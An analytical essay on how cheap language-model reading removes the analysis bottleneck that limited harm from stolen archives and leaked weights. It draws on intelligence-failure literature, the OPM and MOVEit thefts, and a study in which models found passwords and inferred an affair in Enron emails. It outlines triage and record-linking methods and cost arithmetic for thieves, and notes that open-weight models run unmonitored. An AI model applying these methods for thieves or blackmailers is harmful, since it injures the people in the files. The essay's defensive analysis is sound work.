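# How cheap AI analysis changes the harm from stolen data and leaked model weights

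## Why thieves could copy more than they could read

Exfiltration is the copying of data from an organisation's computer systems without permission. Criminals do it for money, and intelligence services do it to learn about other states. The amount they take has grown as these systems have grown, because a company that keeps its mail, contracts and personnel files on connected servers exposes all of them to anyone who breaks in.

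The harm has not always grown in step with the amount stolen. A thief can take several terabytes, enough to hold millions of documents, and years later nobody can point to much resulting damage. Some of this is only a shortage of evidence, since victims of identity fraud seldom learn which leak supplied their details and a spy service has no reason to announce what it found. But some of the gap is real, because a machine copies a file in a fraction of a second, while a person needs minutes to understand one. The analysis bottleneck is the limit set by the time, money and skill needed to find what is useful in data already collected or stolen. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now read text for a tiny fraction of a human reader's wage, so it matters how much protection the bottleneck used to give and how much of it is left.

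AI companies have their own data to protect. As with any company's documents, a thief has to understand their research plans, code and internal messages to profit from them. AI companies also hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights and suitable software and hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. Users can run these open-weight models on their own machines, where the developer can neither monitor nor stop the use, so the models are convenient for analyzing a stolen archive.

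### From a stolen file to harm

Doing damage with stolen data takes roughly six kinds of work: copying the data, making the files readable, triage (a first sort to decide which documents deserve closer reading), interpretation, checking, and use. Language models reduce the effort for some of these far more than for others.

Copying data depends on access and bandwidth, and AI models do little to improve either. *Ransomware Leak Collection & Analysis* (Gautam, 2026) describes copying from the defenders' side. Gautam downloads data that ransomware gangs (criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment) have published on Tor, an anonymity network, to work out what leaked and whom to warn. A very large collection takes weeks to download over a single Tor connection, so he uses ordinary network engineering to open many connections at once.

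The files then arrive in poor shape. Gautam lists database backups, mail archives, code repositories and office documents in deeply nested folders, mixed with operating-system files and application caches that hold nothing of interest. Somebody has to unpack and convert all this before anyone can read it. A model that can run commands does much of this work by writing small scripts, and it also translates. *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary by Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, counts weak English among the reasons ransomware groups could not review what they took.

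AI saves the most time in triage. According to Gautam, analysts working by hand or with simple scripts needed days for a leak of more than a terabyte. They relied on keyword searches and selective sampling, so most of the files stayed unread. He now gives a model the directory listing first. In seconds, it can pick out the folders in a terabyte of data that look like finance, personnel or legal records, and it opens files only after that. This method misses a damaging memo if its folder has a dull name. Gautam warns against trusting a listing that the gang supplied.

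Interpreting a document means working out what it signifies to somebody, such as that a clause lets a customer end a contract or that a column of codes refers to patients. Models can do much of this when the meaning is in the text, but they help less when it depends on something the staff all knew and never wrote down.

Similarly, a model can do only some of the checking. It can compare a draft contract with the signed version if the archive holds both. But someone has to look outside the archive to find out whether a password still works or whether a planned merger has since collapsed. The model's output also needs checking, because models sometimes misread a document or report something that is not in it.

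The last step is using the data, which can take many forms. A fraudster may impersonate the people in the files, or a state may identify another state's agents. In data extortion, criminals demand money for not publishing or selling stolen data, whether or not they also lock the victim's files. Each use requires something besides the ability to read the data, such as a way to collect payment without getting caught or a victim who believes the threat. Lyne and MacColl argue that criminals already had access to more victims than they could handle, and expect AI to matter first in the work that follows a theft. They find little evidence so far that criminals widely use AI for this work.

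### When reading pays

A simple rule connects the cost of reading to the size of the danger. Let *p* be the chance that a document holds something useful to the thief, *v* the value of that thing, and *c* the cost of reading the document. Reading pays when

*p* × *v* > *c*.

For most files in a large archive, *p* is tiny. When *c* is high, the thief reads only where *p* is unusually high, such as in the chief executive's mailbox. The unread files are safe in practice, even though the thief has copies of them. When *c* falls, less promising files become worth reading too.

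At two minutes a file, one person would need about 23,300 hours to read an archive of 700,000 files, or nearly 12 working years of 2,000 hours each. A gang could hire twelve readers and finish in one year, but each recruit would want a share and could talk to the police. At $20 an hour, the reading would cost about $467,000, or 67 cents a file.

A language model could read the same files instead. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. In two minutes a person reads about 500 words, or 700 tokens, and instructions to the model bring the input to 1,000 tokens per file. If the model answers with 100 tokens per file, enough for a verdict and a short reason, it reads 700 million tokens and writes 70 million for the whole archive. The table below uses assumed 2026 prices of $0.25 per million tokens read and $1.50 per million written for a small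 model, and $5 and $25 for a large one. Its last column is based on an assumed value to the thief of $500 per useful file.

| Reader | Cost per file | Cost for 700,000 files | Reading pays if at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at $20 an hour | $0.67 | $467,000 | 1 file in 750 is useful |
| Large model | $0.0075 | $5,250 | 1 file in 67,000 is useful |
| Small model | $0.0004 | $280 | 1 file in 1.25 million is useful |

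With the small model, a single document worth $500 covers the cost of reading the whole archive. This result does not depend on the exact prices. If the average file were ten times longer, the small model's bill would rise to about $1,400, still less than one per cent of the cost of having people read the short files. Scanned pages and photographs cost more to process than plain text, and the price and accuracy of machine reading on a real archive still need to be measured by experiment. But the difference in cost between human readers and the small model is more than a thousandfold, which leaves room for considerable error in the assumptions.

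In the rule, *v* also depends on time. A stolen password loses its value when its owner changes it, and a secret bid is worthless once the winner is public. By the time human readers reach a file in the eighth month, many such secrets have lost their value. Many copies of a model working in parallel can finish within days or less. The rule also applies to old thefts. RUSI recounts that after British police disrupted the LockBit ransomware group in 2024, it emerged that the group had kept stolen data even when victims had paid to have it deleted. Storage is cheap, so thieves can keep an archive that was not worth reading in the year of the theft, and it may be worth reading now.

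This arithmetic understates the thief's work because it leaves out checking the files the model selects. Suppose the model marks one file in a hundred as interesting. A person would then have 7,000 files to look at, which would take about 233 hours, or nearly six weeks of full-time work, and cost about $4,700. That is nearly 17 times the cost of having the small model select them. Human time therefore still limits a thief who wants to be sure of the findings, though much less than if people had to read every file.

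Connecting documents costs more than reading them singly. An archive of 700,000 files contains about 245 billion pairs, and having the small model read every pair, at 2,000 tokens each, would cost more than $120 million. A sensible thief would instead have the model extract the names, dates and account numbers from each file into an index, then read together only the files that share an entry. If each extraction takes 500 tokens of output and each file has ten candidate partners, the extraction costs about $700 and the comparison about $2,300. The $3,000 total is roughly ten times the cost of reading the files singly, but still trivial compared with a human wage. However, the index can miss connections between files that describe the same event in different words. It also links strangers who share a surname, and every false match adds to the checking.

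### What the study of intelligence found

Intelligence services had this problem before thieves did. They have collected more than they could read since long before the personal computer, and people who studied them have written about what goes wrong. Much of that writing is about warning of military attack, which is harder than looking for passport numbers, so its lessons apply only partly to stolen data.

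Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who worked for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied why the United States failed to foresee the Japanese attack on its fleet in December 1941. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), a collection of writings by her and her husband Albert, quotes the central findings of her book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American analysts had the relevant materials, she wrote, but failed because of "a plethora of irrelevant ones". She described the problem in terms of signals and noise, which she borrowed from engineering. The analysts were also scattered among the military services.

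Wohlstetter also found a difficulty that faster reading would not have solved. The signals that look like unmistakable warnings in hindsight were ambiguous in December 1941, and some were even inconsistent with an attack on Hawaii. Each of the wrong interpretations had a good deal of evidence behind it and looked wrong only after the attack. A machine that read every intercept on the day it came in would have brought the warnings together, but it would also have collected the evidence for the wrong interpretations.

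Richards Heuer wrote articles for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986 and later collected them in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which describes them as a translation of cognitive psychology for intelligence analysts (Heuer, 1999). One chapter, *Do You Really Need More Information?* (CIA, 1999), disputes the assumption that analysts go wrong mainly for lack of data. Its main evidence is the psychologist Paul Slovic's study of betting on horses.

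Slovic showed eight experienced handicappers, who predict horse-race results, a list of 88 facts of the kind found on a horse's past-performance chart, such as the weight it would carry and its jockey's record. Each man chose the 5 facts he would most want to have, then the 10, 20 and 40. Slovic then gave them real data from 40 past races, with the horses and races disguised. They ranked the top five finishers in each race four times, using 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts per horse, and stated their confidence each time. Average accuracy stayed the same as the number of facts increased, though three handicappers got worse, two got better and three did not change. All eight grew steadily more confident. Their confidence matched their accuracy well with 5 facts, but they were overconfident with 40.

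The study is weak evidence because it tested only eight people and comes from an unpublished 1973 manuscript. Its design also favours the result somewhat, because each man first received the facts he considered most useful. But Heuer reports similar results from other studies. In a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, 32 psychologists read a case file in four instalments and answered 25 questions about the subject's personality after each. Their confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy barely improved. In a later study of medical diagnosis, students who said their method was to collect information thoroughly were significantly less accurate than average. Heuer cautions against taking such findings at face value, because extra information does improve judgement in some circumstances.

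Heuer argues that new information improves accuracy when it gives analysts a correct value for one of the few factors that matter, or a better idea of which factors those are. Most of the information analysts handle is either more detail about factors already in the analysis or facts about factors that make little difference, and it adds almost nothing to accuracy. The value of more data also depends on the task. In what Heuer calls data-driven analysis, such as judging whether a military division is ready for combat, the rules for interpreting the evidence are settled, and accuracy depends on having complete and correct data. In conceptually driven analysis, such as interpreting an unexpected political event abroad, nobody agrees on which factors matter, and the answer depends at least as much on the analyst's theory as on the data.

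Finding bank details in a stolen archive is a data-driven task. The rules for recognizing them are settled, so a criminal who reads the whole archive will find more than one who reads part of it. Working out where a competitor's research is heading is a conceptual task, and reading ten thousand more internal emails may make a rival company more confident in a wrong guess.

Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable and that reorganising the analysts will not end them. Evidence is ambiguous, and reforms meant to prevent the last failure decay with time. He attributed the major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and much less to analysts who missed relevant data. He gave the Yom Kippur War as an example. The Israeli command thought an attack was more likely in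 May 1973 than in October, when it came. The chief of staff had been wrong in May, so by October he had lost the standing to challenge his intelligence officers.

Betts acknowledged that volume was a burden. He remarked in a footnote that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he never had time to read all the analyses that bore on his work. But he argued that the larger failures would continue even if that burden were removed. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, restates this position as the paradox that significant failures happen even though accurate signals are always somewhere in the system beforehand.

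Thieves have one advantage over the presidents and generals Betts describes. A government that misses one warning may lose a fleet, but an extortionist who overlooks nine damaging documents can still profit from the tenth. This difference limits how much the literature on warning can reassure victims. The advantage is greatest for thieves who need only one useful item, and small for those who need an accurate picture of the whole.

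The mosaic effect is the disclosure of something sensitive by combining pieces that are harmless on their own. For example, a hotel invoice with a town and a date, combined with a calendar entry containing two initials, may reveal which company an executive was secretly trying to buy. The reading rule given above misses such cases because each piece alone has a value close to zero. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, traced how the American government used the idea in court. Agencies refused requests for innocuous records, arguing that an adversary might combine them with others, and did so more aggressively after the attacks of September 2001. Pozen judged the theory "essentially valid" but objected that agencies applied it through unfalsifiable claims that invited abuse. He wanted judges to examine those claims more closely.

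Heuer was more critical of the mosaic comparison. He wrote that analysts commonly find pieces that fit many different pictures, and that they tend to form a picture first and then select the pieces to match. He preferred to compare the analyst with a doctor, who forms several hypotheses and orders the test that will tell them apart. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because some records fit together in only one way. If two records share a definite key, such as an employee number, a machine can join them without any theory of what it is looking at. Heuer's objection still applies in full to hints about somebody's intentions, which fit together in many ways. Cheap AI analysis also partly answers Pozen's complaint, because an organisation that holds a copy of the stolen files can now run the linking itself and see what emerges. Previously, it could only assert that something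 might.

### Two predictions

These texts suggest that cheap AI analysis should help a thief most with searching for items and linking them. Wohlstetter's analysts could not do either fast enough, and both are data-driven in Heuer's sense. Thefts of large, mixed archives should therefore become more harmful, especially where the damaging items are rare, easy to recognise and spread among dull ones. The theft of a single, neat table of card numbers should change little, because the thief could already read it without AI.

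The other prediction is that cheap AI analysis should help thieves least with judgement, deception and deciding what to do. How much a victim will pay depends on its insurance, its lawyers and the temper of its board, and the stolen archive may hold little about any of these. A false document planted among real ones deceives just as well when the thief reads it sooner, and if the thief then finds a second planted document that agrees with the first, Heuer's experiments suggest that the thief's confidence will rise. As for decisions, the leaders Betts described had correct estimates and still chose badly.

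This second prediction is less secure than the first. Heuer's evidence is about people, who he says weigh only a few factors at a time while believing they weigh many, and a language model may not have that limit. Models also supply expertise in law, finance and negotiation that a small gang would otherwise have to hire, so they may improve the gang's judgement as well as its reading. The prediction depends mainly on whether the facts the thief needs are in the stolen files. If they are not, analysing the files at lower cost will not supply them.

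## Two large thefts before cheap analysis: US personnel files and MOVEit

Two thefts from before AI made stolen data cheap to analyse give a rough idea of how much the difficulty of analysis protected victims. In one, hackers whom security firms tied to China copied records on about 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which announced the theft in 2015. In the other, a criminal group called Clop used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to copy data belonging to more than 2,000 organisations in 2023. Unlike a small gang, which has to make money from the files it steals, a large state can pay analysts for years without earning anything from the data.

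### Records that were already in order

OPM is the personnel department of the US federal government and oversees more than two million background investigations a year. Applicants for a security clearance fill in Standard Form 86, which is 127 pages long according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They list where they have lived, studied and worked, name relatives and acquaintances, and answer questions about their health, finances and any criminal record.

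According to OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, a web page for the victims, the hackers took the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people from the investigation databases. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and most of the other 1.8 million were applicants' spouses or partners. Some records included findings from investigators' interviews, and about 5.6 million included fingerprints. The hackers also took the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former employees. About 600,000 of those employees were not in the investigation databases, so the hackers took data on 22.1 million people in total.

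The dates of the thefts come from an investigation by the Republican staff of a House committee, reported in Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). The hackers entered OPM's network in July 2012. They copied the background investigations in July and August 2014, the personnel files that December and the fingerprints on 26 March 2015. OPM began logging traffic to and from the investigation system only in March 2014, so nobody knows what the hackers copied during about 17 months of the intrusion.

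A thief with these records had little sorting to do. The investigation data sat on a single mainframe, Dark Reading reported, and applicants had answered a standard set of questions. If the stolen copies kept the database's fields, an intelligence service could use ordinary software to list everyone who had studied in Beijing, or everyone with both large debts and a relative in China. Under the reading rule, most records had a fair chance of being useful, and software could pick out the best ones without anyone reading the rest. Analysts still had to read the interview findings, but they could use the forms to choose which applicants' findings to read.

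Much of the data also keeps its value. A person can change a password but not a fingerprint, and a list of someone's relatives stays useful for decades.

OPM had made the theft easier by putting the records on a network. Security Affairs quoted Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, as saying that nobody would have thought of OPM as a target for espionage during the Cold War, partly because of "the nature of paper files". At a hearing of the House Oversight Committee (2015), Chairman Jason Chaffetz said it was unclear why so much clearance information had been readily available on the system.

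### How China may have used the records

Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* is the fullest public account. Around 2013, according to three former US officials, American intelligence noticed that China was rapidly identifying undercover CIA officers who flew into African and European countries. In some cases, Chinese operatives began watching the officers as soon as they cleared passport control. CIA officials came to believe that China had combined several stolen datasets, such as travel, health and government personnel records.

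Comparing lists can expose a spy even if no single list identifies one. CIA officers abroad often pose as diplomats. The Council on Foreign Relations described the fear that China might obtain a complete list of federal employees that left out those who work in intelligence. A supposed diplomat with no State Department employment record would then stand out. If China also knew which of its own officials that person was meeting, it could find the CIA's sources. This is the easiest kind of mosaic effect to exploit, because the lists can be matched by name and birth date.

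The Council's analysis argued that the damage was unlikely to be so great, because the CIA was good at its work and the United States could limit its losses if it knew what the hackers had taken, which the analysis said it did. The gap in the logs weakens the second reason.

China also seems to have been able to do this work. A former senior National Security Agency official told Foreign Policy that between about 2010 and 2012 Chinese agencies moved from just stealing large data sets to rapidly sifting them for use. American officials saw China placing intelligence facilities next to language and data-processing centres. Two former CIA officials said that by about 2010 China had databases of flights and passenger lists for spying. If these accounts are right, China dealt with the analysis bottleneck by spending money on staff and computers, years before language models could help.

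However, almost all the important claims come from unnamed people, and the named officials confirmed less. William Evanina, then the top US counterintelligence official, said China collects bulk personal data to track people it sees as enemies. Douglas Wise, a former senior CIA official, described a damage assessment and changes to how the agencies screen applicants. Foreign Policy quotes no named official saying that China used an OPM record to identify a particular officer, and it reports that American officials lacked "a smoking gun". The CIA declined to comment, and the Chinese embassy did not respond.

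The dates are also a problem, because the hackers copied the background investigations in the summer of 2014. The officials noticed the exposures around 2013, and some suspicious approaches to officials' spouses in 2012, so those copies cannot explain either. The hackers were already in the network, though, and may have taken other records during the months without logs. China could also have relied on its travel databases, or on what it learned when it broke up the CIA's network of sources in China between 2010 and 2012.

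A report from August 2015 fits the dates better. The Los Angeles Times, quoted in Truthdig's *China and Russia Are Cross-Indexing Hacked Data to Identify U.S. Spies*, reported that foreign services had compromised at least one secret network of American engineers and scientists who helped undercover operatives. It attributed this to combining hacked databases, including clearance applications, airline records and medical insurance forms. Its sources were two US officials, again unnamed.

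China probably searched the OPM records, since it had the means and a strong reason to do so. It is much less certain that the records exposed particular officers, and the evidence is weakest for the best-known cases, which date from around 2013.

### One flaw and thousands of victims

Progress Software sells MOVEit to organisations that need to send one another large or sensitive files. In May 2023 Clop exploited a zero-day in MOVEit, meaning a flaw that attackers use before the maker has fixed it. The flaw allowed SQL injection, in which an outsider puts database commands into a web request and the server runs them. Clop used it to install a web shell, a small program that runs commands sent over the internet. Team Cymru's *Cl0p Til you Drop* explains that the web shell then called MOVEit's own functions to decrypt the stored files. Encryption didn't protect the files from Clop because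 Clop controlled the program that held the keys, though it would have protected them from someone who stole the disks.

Clop prepared the attack well in advance. Team Cymru, a security company, cites research that traced automated probing of MOVEit servers back to July 2021. Clop attacked over a holiday weekend in the United States, when fewer staff were watching. Progress sent out a warning on 30 May and a patch the next day, according to Insurance Journal (2023), and many customers installed the patch in time.

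Clop's thefts affected far more organisations than it attacked, because companies hold one another's data. SecurityWeek reported, for example, that Clop obtained information on millions of people through PBI, a firm that does research for pension funds and financial companies. A pension fund could have its members' records stolen even if it had never used MOVEit.

The security company Emsisoft counted 597 victims in early August 2023 and 988 by 24 August. Lawfare later reported a total of 2,773 organisations, and NCC Group said data on nearly 90 million people may have leaked. Emsisoft's tally is an estimate because it draws on the criminals' website as well as official filings, TechTarget explained.

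Copying the data was easier for Clop than dealing with the victims. RUSI found signs that the number of victims caused the group operational difficulties. According to Team Cymru, Clop publicly admitted that it could not reply to every victim who contacted it. Team Cymru thinks the group would rather negotiate slowly than take on more members. A gang that considers hiring people to read stolen data faces the same choice between working slowly and adding members.

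### What Clop earned

The most widely repeated figure for MOVEit, that Clop might earn $75–100 million, is a forecast. It comes from *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023), which Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, published in July 2023 while the campaign was still going on. Coveware expected the money to come from a handful of victims paying very large ransoms, because Clop had sharply raised its demands and very few victims were negotiating. Sophos, however, described industry estimates of the same size as assuming that 10 per cent of victims would pay, which would be far more than a handful.

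Later evidence suggests lower figures. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* put the share of MOVEit victims who paid at about 2.5 per cent, which would mean 50 to 75 of the 2,000 to 3,000 affected organisations. GuidePoint Security's *The Economics of Clop’s Zero-Day Campaigns* used cryptocurrency transaction records to confirm six payments totalling at least $34.3 million, the largest of which was $10 million. The number of payments and their total are minimums, since investigators can count only the payments they can link to Clop.

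Clop used the same method before MOVEit and has used it several times since. The table below covers its main thefts through 2025. The payment shares are Coveware's estimates, and the figures for confirmed payments come from GuidePoint.

| Software and date | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Confirmed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2020–21 | 100 to over 300 | about 25% | no figure |
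| GoAnywhere, early 2023 | 100–150 | about 20% | 3, worth $5.3 million |
| MOVEit, mid-2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% | 6, worth $34.3 million |
| Cleo, 2024–25 | over 350 | none among Coveware's cases | 9, worth $12.4 million |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | 234 claimed by Clop | no figure, but very low | 1, worth $3 million |

The two companies' figures do not match. A fifth of the GoAnywhere victims would be 20 to 30 payers, but GuidePoint confirmed only three. For Cleo, Coveware recorded no payments, while GuidePoint confirmed nine. Coveware sees only the victims who hire it, and GuidePoint sees only the payments it can trace, so neither company's numbers are reliable as totals. But both companies describe a business that has become much less profitable since 2023.

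In June 2026 attackers began exploiting a flaw in Windchill and FlexPLM, programs that manufacturers and retailers use to store product designs. *Список чертежей в простом .txt* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, relayed findings that the intruders may have left a file on the server listing the data they had found. Making such a list would be a first step towards triage, though a simple script can do it without AI. The link to the Clop ransomware group was still unproven in July. By mid-August the group had listed more than 40 organisations on its website, including Shell and Philips, according to *Cl0p Ransomware Group Names Over 40 Victims of PTC Windchill Campaign* (Kovacs, 2026). In *The long tail of Clop’s PTC hack is just beginning to emerge* (Kapko, 2026), two companies, Toast and Zebra, confirmed intrusions but described the effects as limited.

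### How much the bottleneck explains

The two thefts differ in too many ways for us to conclude that China succeeded because it had analysts and Clop struggled because it had none. China had one large, orderly collection, while Clop had a mixture of files from thousands of unrelated organisations. They also had different aims. A spy service can use a record without its owner's knowledge, but an extortionist, however many analysts it has, earns nothing unless the victim decides to pay.

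Clop's own campaigns make a better comparison, because the group and its method stayed much the same. MOVEit had at least ten times as many direct victims as either of the two earlier campaigns, according to SC Media, and the share who paid fell from about 20 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. We would expect such a fall if a small group had too many victims to read about and negotiate with. But Clop raised its demands at the same time, which could also have discouraged victims from paying.

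The later campaigns fit the bottleneck explanation less well. With Cleo and Oracle, the number of victims fell back to a few hundred, so Clop had more time for each, yet the share who paid did not recover. Coveware attributes the Cleo result to the stolen data not being very sensitive. That does not explain the Oracle result, because Oracle's E-Business Suite often holds important commercial and operational records. Most of the Oracle victims also could not work out what Clop had taken, which in 2021 would have made them more likely to pay, but very few even replied.

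Coveware says this is because victims have learned that paying achieves little. They still have to notify regulators and the people affected, they may still face lawsuits, and they cannot check that the gang has deleted its copy. This is true however carefully the gang has read the files. GuidePoint adds that stolen data creates less urgency than locked computers. It estimates that Clop made about $15 million from Cleo and Oracle together, while Akira, which also locks its victims' systems, took in more than $73 million in 2025.

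There is still some evidence that sorting the data was a burden. GuidePoint lists organising many terabytes from hundreds of victims among the demands on Clop's resources. In the Oracle campaign, Clop was stealing data by August 2025 but did not send its extortion emails until 29 September. It may have spent those weeks sorting files, though GuidePoint notes that it may instead have been waiting for the victims' logs to expire. The emails were short and general. Victims who replied could get a list of the stolen files and ask for samples, both of which a gang can provide without understanding the files.

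A demand that quoted the most damaging document in the archive might have worked better. We can't tell from Clop's results, because there is no sign that it tried such demands on a large scale. The group seems to have reduced how much it had to read by choosing its targets well. Team Cymru argues that the value of the data a program holds best predicts which software Clop attacks. A server full of engineering drawings, for example, needs less sorting than one full of miscellaneous attachments.

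The analysis bottleneck therefore probably limited what Clop could do with individual files, and it may partly explain why payments fell during MOVEit. Victims' refusal to pay better explains the poor results since then. In the OPM case, the records were orderly and a spy could use them without anyone's consent, which may have mattered as much as the number of analysts.

### Losses that thieves' earnings do not show

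Victims can lose a great deal even when the thief earns nothing. The claim that large thefts used to do little damage also comes partly from counting what the thieves gained. The US government first signed a $20 million contract for credit monitoring and identity protection for the 4.2 million people whose personnel files the hackers had taken, according to the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016). For the 21.5 million people in the investigation databases, who included most of the 4.2 million, it used a new government-wide arrangement worth an estimated $500 million, which other agencies could also use. Congress then extended the protection to ten years. The government had to pay for this protection whether or not anyone misused the data.

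Emsisoft considered it impossible to calculate the cost of MOVEit accurately but, as Security Affairs reported, suggested a rough method based on a 2023 IBM study's average cost of $165 per stolen record. Multiplying that by the 62 million people in one of the later tallies gives about $10 billion, roughly 300 times the ransom payments that GuidePoint confirmed. The true cost could be much lower, since the cost per record may differ in a theft this large, but even a tenth of that sum would be far more than Clop earned.

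Fraud is harder to count. People affected by the OPM theft sued the agency, saying that criminals had opened accounts and filed false tax returns in their names. The trial court dismissed the case, partly because the plaintiffs had not linked the misuse to OPM. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed much of that decision in *In re OPM* (2019). K&L Gates' *Deepening the Divide* (2019) quotes the majority as saying that "espionage and identity theft are not mutually exclusive". But a court deciding whether to dismiss a case accepts the plaintiffs' factual claims as true, so the ruling does not establish that the fraud came from OPM's data.

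Judge Stephen Williams, who dissented in part, thought the theft looked like espionage. According to JD Supra, he also pointed out that the plaintiffs had not claimed that people in the stolen files faced a higher risk of identity theft than anyone else. This is a fair objection, but any such increase would be hard to detect. If one person in a hundred suffers identity fraud each year anyway, about 215,000 of the 21.5 million people would suffer it without any theft from OPM. Another 10,000 cases caused by the theft would raise the total by less than 5 per cent, and no victim could tell whether the theft had caused hers.

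The lack of traced harm is therefore weak evidence that little harm occurred. The cases support the narrower claim that thieves who stole large, mixed archives often gained less from them than their size suggested.

Some of the harm may still be to come. In September 2026 ShinyHunters, a rival criminal group, claimed to have hacked Clop and threatened to extort it. Kobie (2026) reported in *‘Cyber criminal groups suffer from the same security weaknesses they routinely exploit’* that experts warned Clop's earlier victims could suffer if their data leaked. Anyone who obtained those files now could search them with far better language models than were available to Clop in 2023.

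## What a language model found in the Enron emails

A few private archives have become public, so researchers can use them to measure how well a language model searches private data. The best known is the email of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after an accounting fraud. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) ran several models over these emails, and over phone recordings, photographs and scanned government files, to see what a criminal could find and what the search would cost.

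They describe the value of an attack with a simple formula:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of developing the attack.

Finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it costs about the same whether the software has a thousand users or a million, so attackers have needed either many victims or a few very rich ones. They could spend weeks on one bank or send the same attack to millions of people. Hardly anyone could tailor an attack to each of those millions, because that took human work on every victim. Ransomware is a typical mass attack. Attackers make the same demand of everyone, since most people want their files back, even though a particular victim might pay far more to keep one letter private.

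Suppose an attack costs $100,000 to develop and reaches 10,000 people, who pay an average of $30 each. The criminals make a profit of $200,000. Suppose a demand based on each victim's own secrets would raise the average payment to $60. If someone spends a 40-hour week reading each victim's mail at $20 an hour, that costs $800 per victim and the criminals lose money. Reading the mail increases their profit only if it costs less than the extra $30 it brings in per victim.

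Carlini and colleagues limit the argument to criminals who want money. They think states already have the resources for deep attacks and would gain little from the models of 2025. This fits the OPM case, where China seems to have paid for staff and computers years earlier.

### Passwords and card numbers

The Enron collection holds about half a million emails that 150 employees sent or received. Carlini and colleagues first looked for short strings with a recognisable form, such as passwords, credit card numbers and US Social Security numbers. To stop such strings from leaving their networks, companies already use data loss prevention tools, which rely largely on patterns and keywords. The team compared one of these tools, Google's Sensitive Data Protection, with language models.

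Google's tool found slightly more than 300 passwords with a precision (the share of flagged items that are genuine) just below 70 per cent. A language model found more than 600 with a precision above 95 per cent. But Google's tool processed the whole collection for $1.50, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most cost-efficient models of the time, cost $60 to $100. The team calculated that the model was worth the extra money if a single password was worth more than 40 cents to the thief, or a card number more than $4.48.

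So the analysis bottleneck protected only some of these passwords. For $1.50, anyone could already find about half of what the model found. The model's advantage was in finding passwords that people had mentioned in ordinary sentences, without the cues a pattern-matching tool needs.

The language model's advantage over Google's tool was larger in some other languages. The team translated 1,000 Enron documents, half of which contained passwords. Google's tool did about as well in French, German, Russian and Spanish as in English. In Japanese it found 233 passwords, roughly 100 fewer than in English, and in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin it found only 21. The language model's count varied by no more than 6 per cent between languages. Translated emails are probably tidier than emails people wrote in those languages, so the model might do somewhat worse on real ones.

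### An affair that no single email revealed

Anyone who opens an email containing a password can see it, but other secrets are not written down anywhere, and a reader has to infer them from several documents.

To test this, Carlini and colleagues sorted the emails into 150 overlapping sets, one for each employee, and gave each set to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's strongest models. They asked it to describe in detail everyone the employee was emailing, and did not mention affairs or blackmail. For one employee, an options trader, the model described a woman who seemed to be his wife, because the two discussed groceries and errands and wrote affectionately. It also described a colleague with whom he exchanged flirtatious messages and arranged to meet for breakfast, and concluded, correctly according to the team, that this "appears to be an extramarital affair".

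A message about groceries reveals nothing by itself, and colleagues often have breakfast together. The affair becomes apparent only when a reader knows that the man is married to another woman and sees what tone he uses with each of them. This is the harder kind of mosaic effect, because no employee number or other key links the pieces. A keyword search would do little to help a thief who did not already suspect the affair.

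Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that could reliably make this inference, and running it over the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. There is also much less evidence than for passwords, because the team reported only one affair and didn't report how many relationships the model misjudged or missed. One success shows that such an inference is possible, but a thief couldn't use it to estimate how often the model is right.

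Carlini (2025), the Enron paper's lead author, later argued in *Are large language models worth it?* that attackers could have a model process every file on a victim's computer and write a blackmail letter for that person. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, he called it very likely that "there exists something that is blackmailable for every person". That may be true, but one reported affair among 150 employees is weak support for it. A blackmailer also needs a secret that the victim would pay to hide, which excludes many that are only embarrassing.

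### Recordings, photographs and scans

Stolen archives often contain material other than plain text. Carlini and colleagues gave a Google model 680 recordings of Enron phone calls and meetings, averaging about two minutes each. The model transcribed each one and rated anything sensitive on a five-step scale. It found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company, and a handful of remarks about illegal acts and secret codes. It flagged as possible market manipulation one call in which somebody asked for a made-up reason to shut down equipment. The run cost at most $15. Paying a person $20 an hour just to listen to all 23 hours of recordings once would have cost about $460.

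The team then put all the transcripts into a single prompt and asked what would embarrass the employees personally. For less than $2, a newer Google model picked out a conversation in which a man talked about applying for another job, his father's failing health, his daughters' schooling and what a colleague would be paid. The first search also covered personal matters, but it rated each recording separately, while the second ranked its findings across all of them. Once a thief has paid for transcription, each further question costs very little.

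The team also used 540 photographs that one of the researchers had taken with his phone in 2024. Llama 3.2 Vision described each picture, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarised the descriptions. The summary included relatives' names, birth dates, addresses and professions, the researcher's travels, and medical information from a scanned invoice. The pictures came from only one person's phone, and the location data that phones store with pictures would have revealed some of the travel without a model. But Llama is open-weight, so a thief could use it on stolen pictures without being observed.

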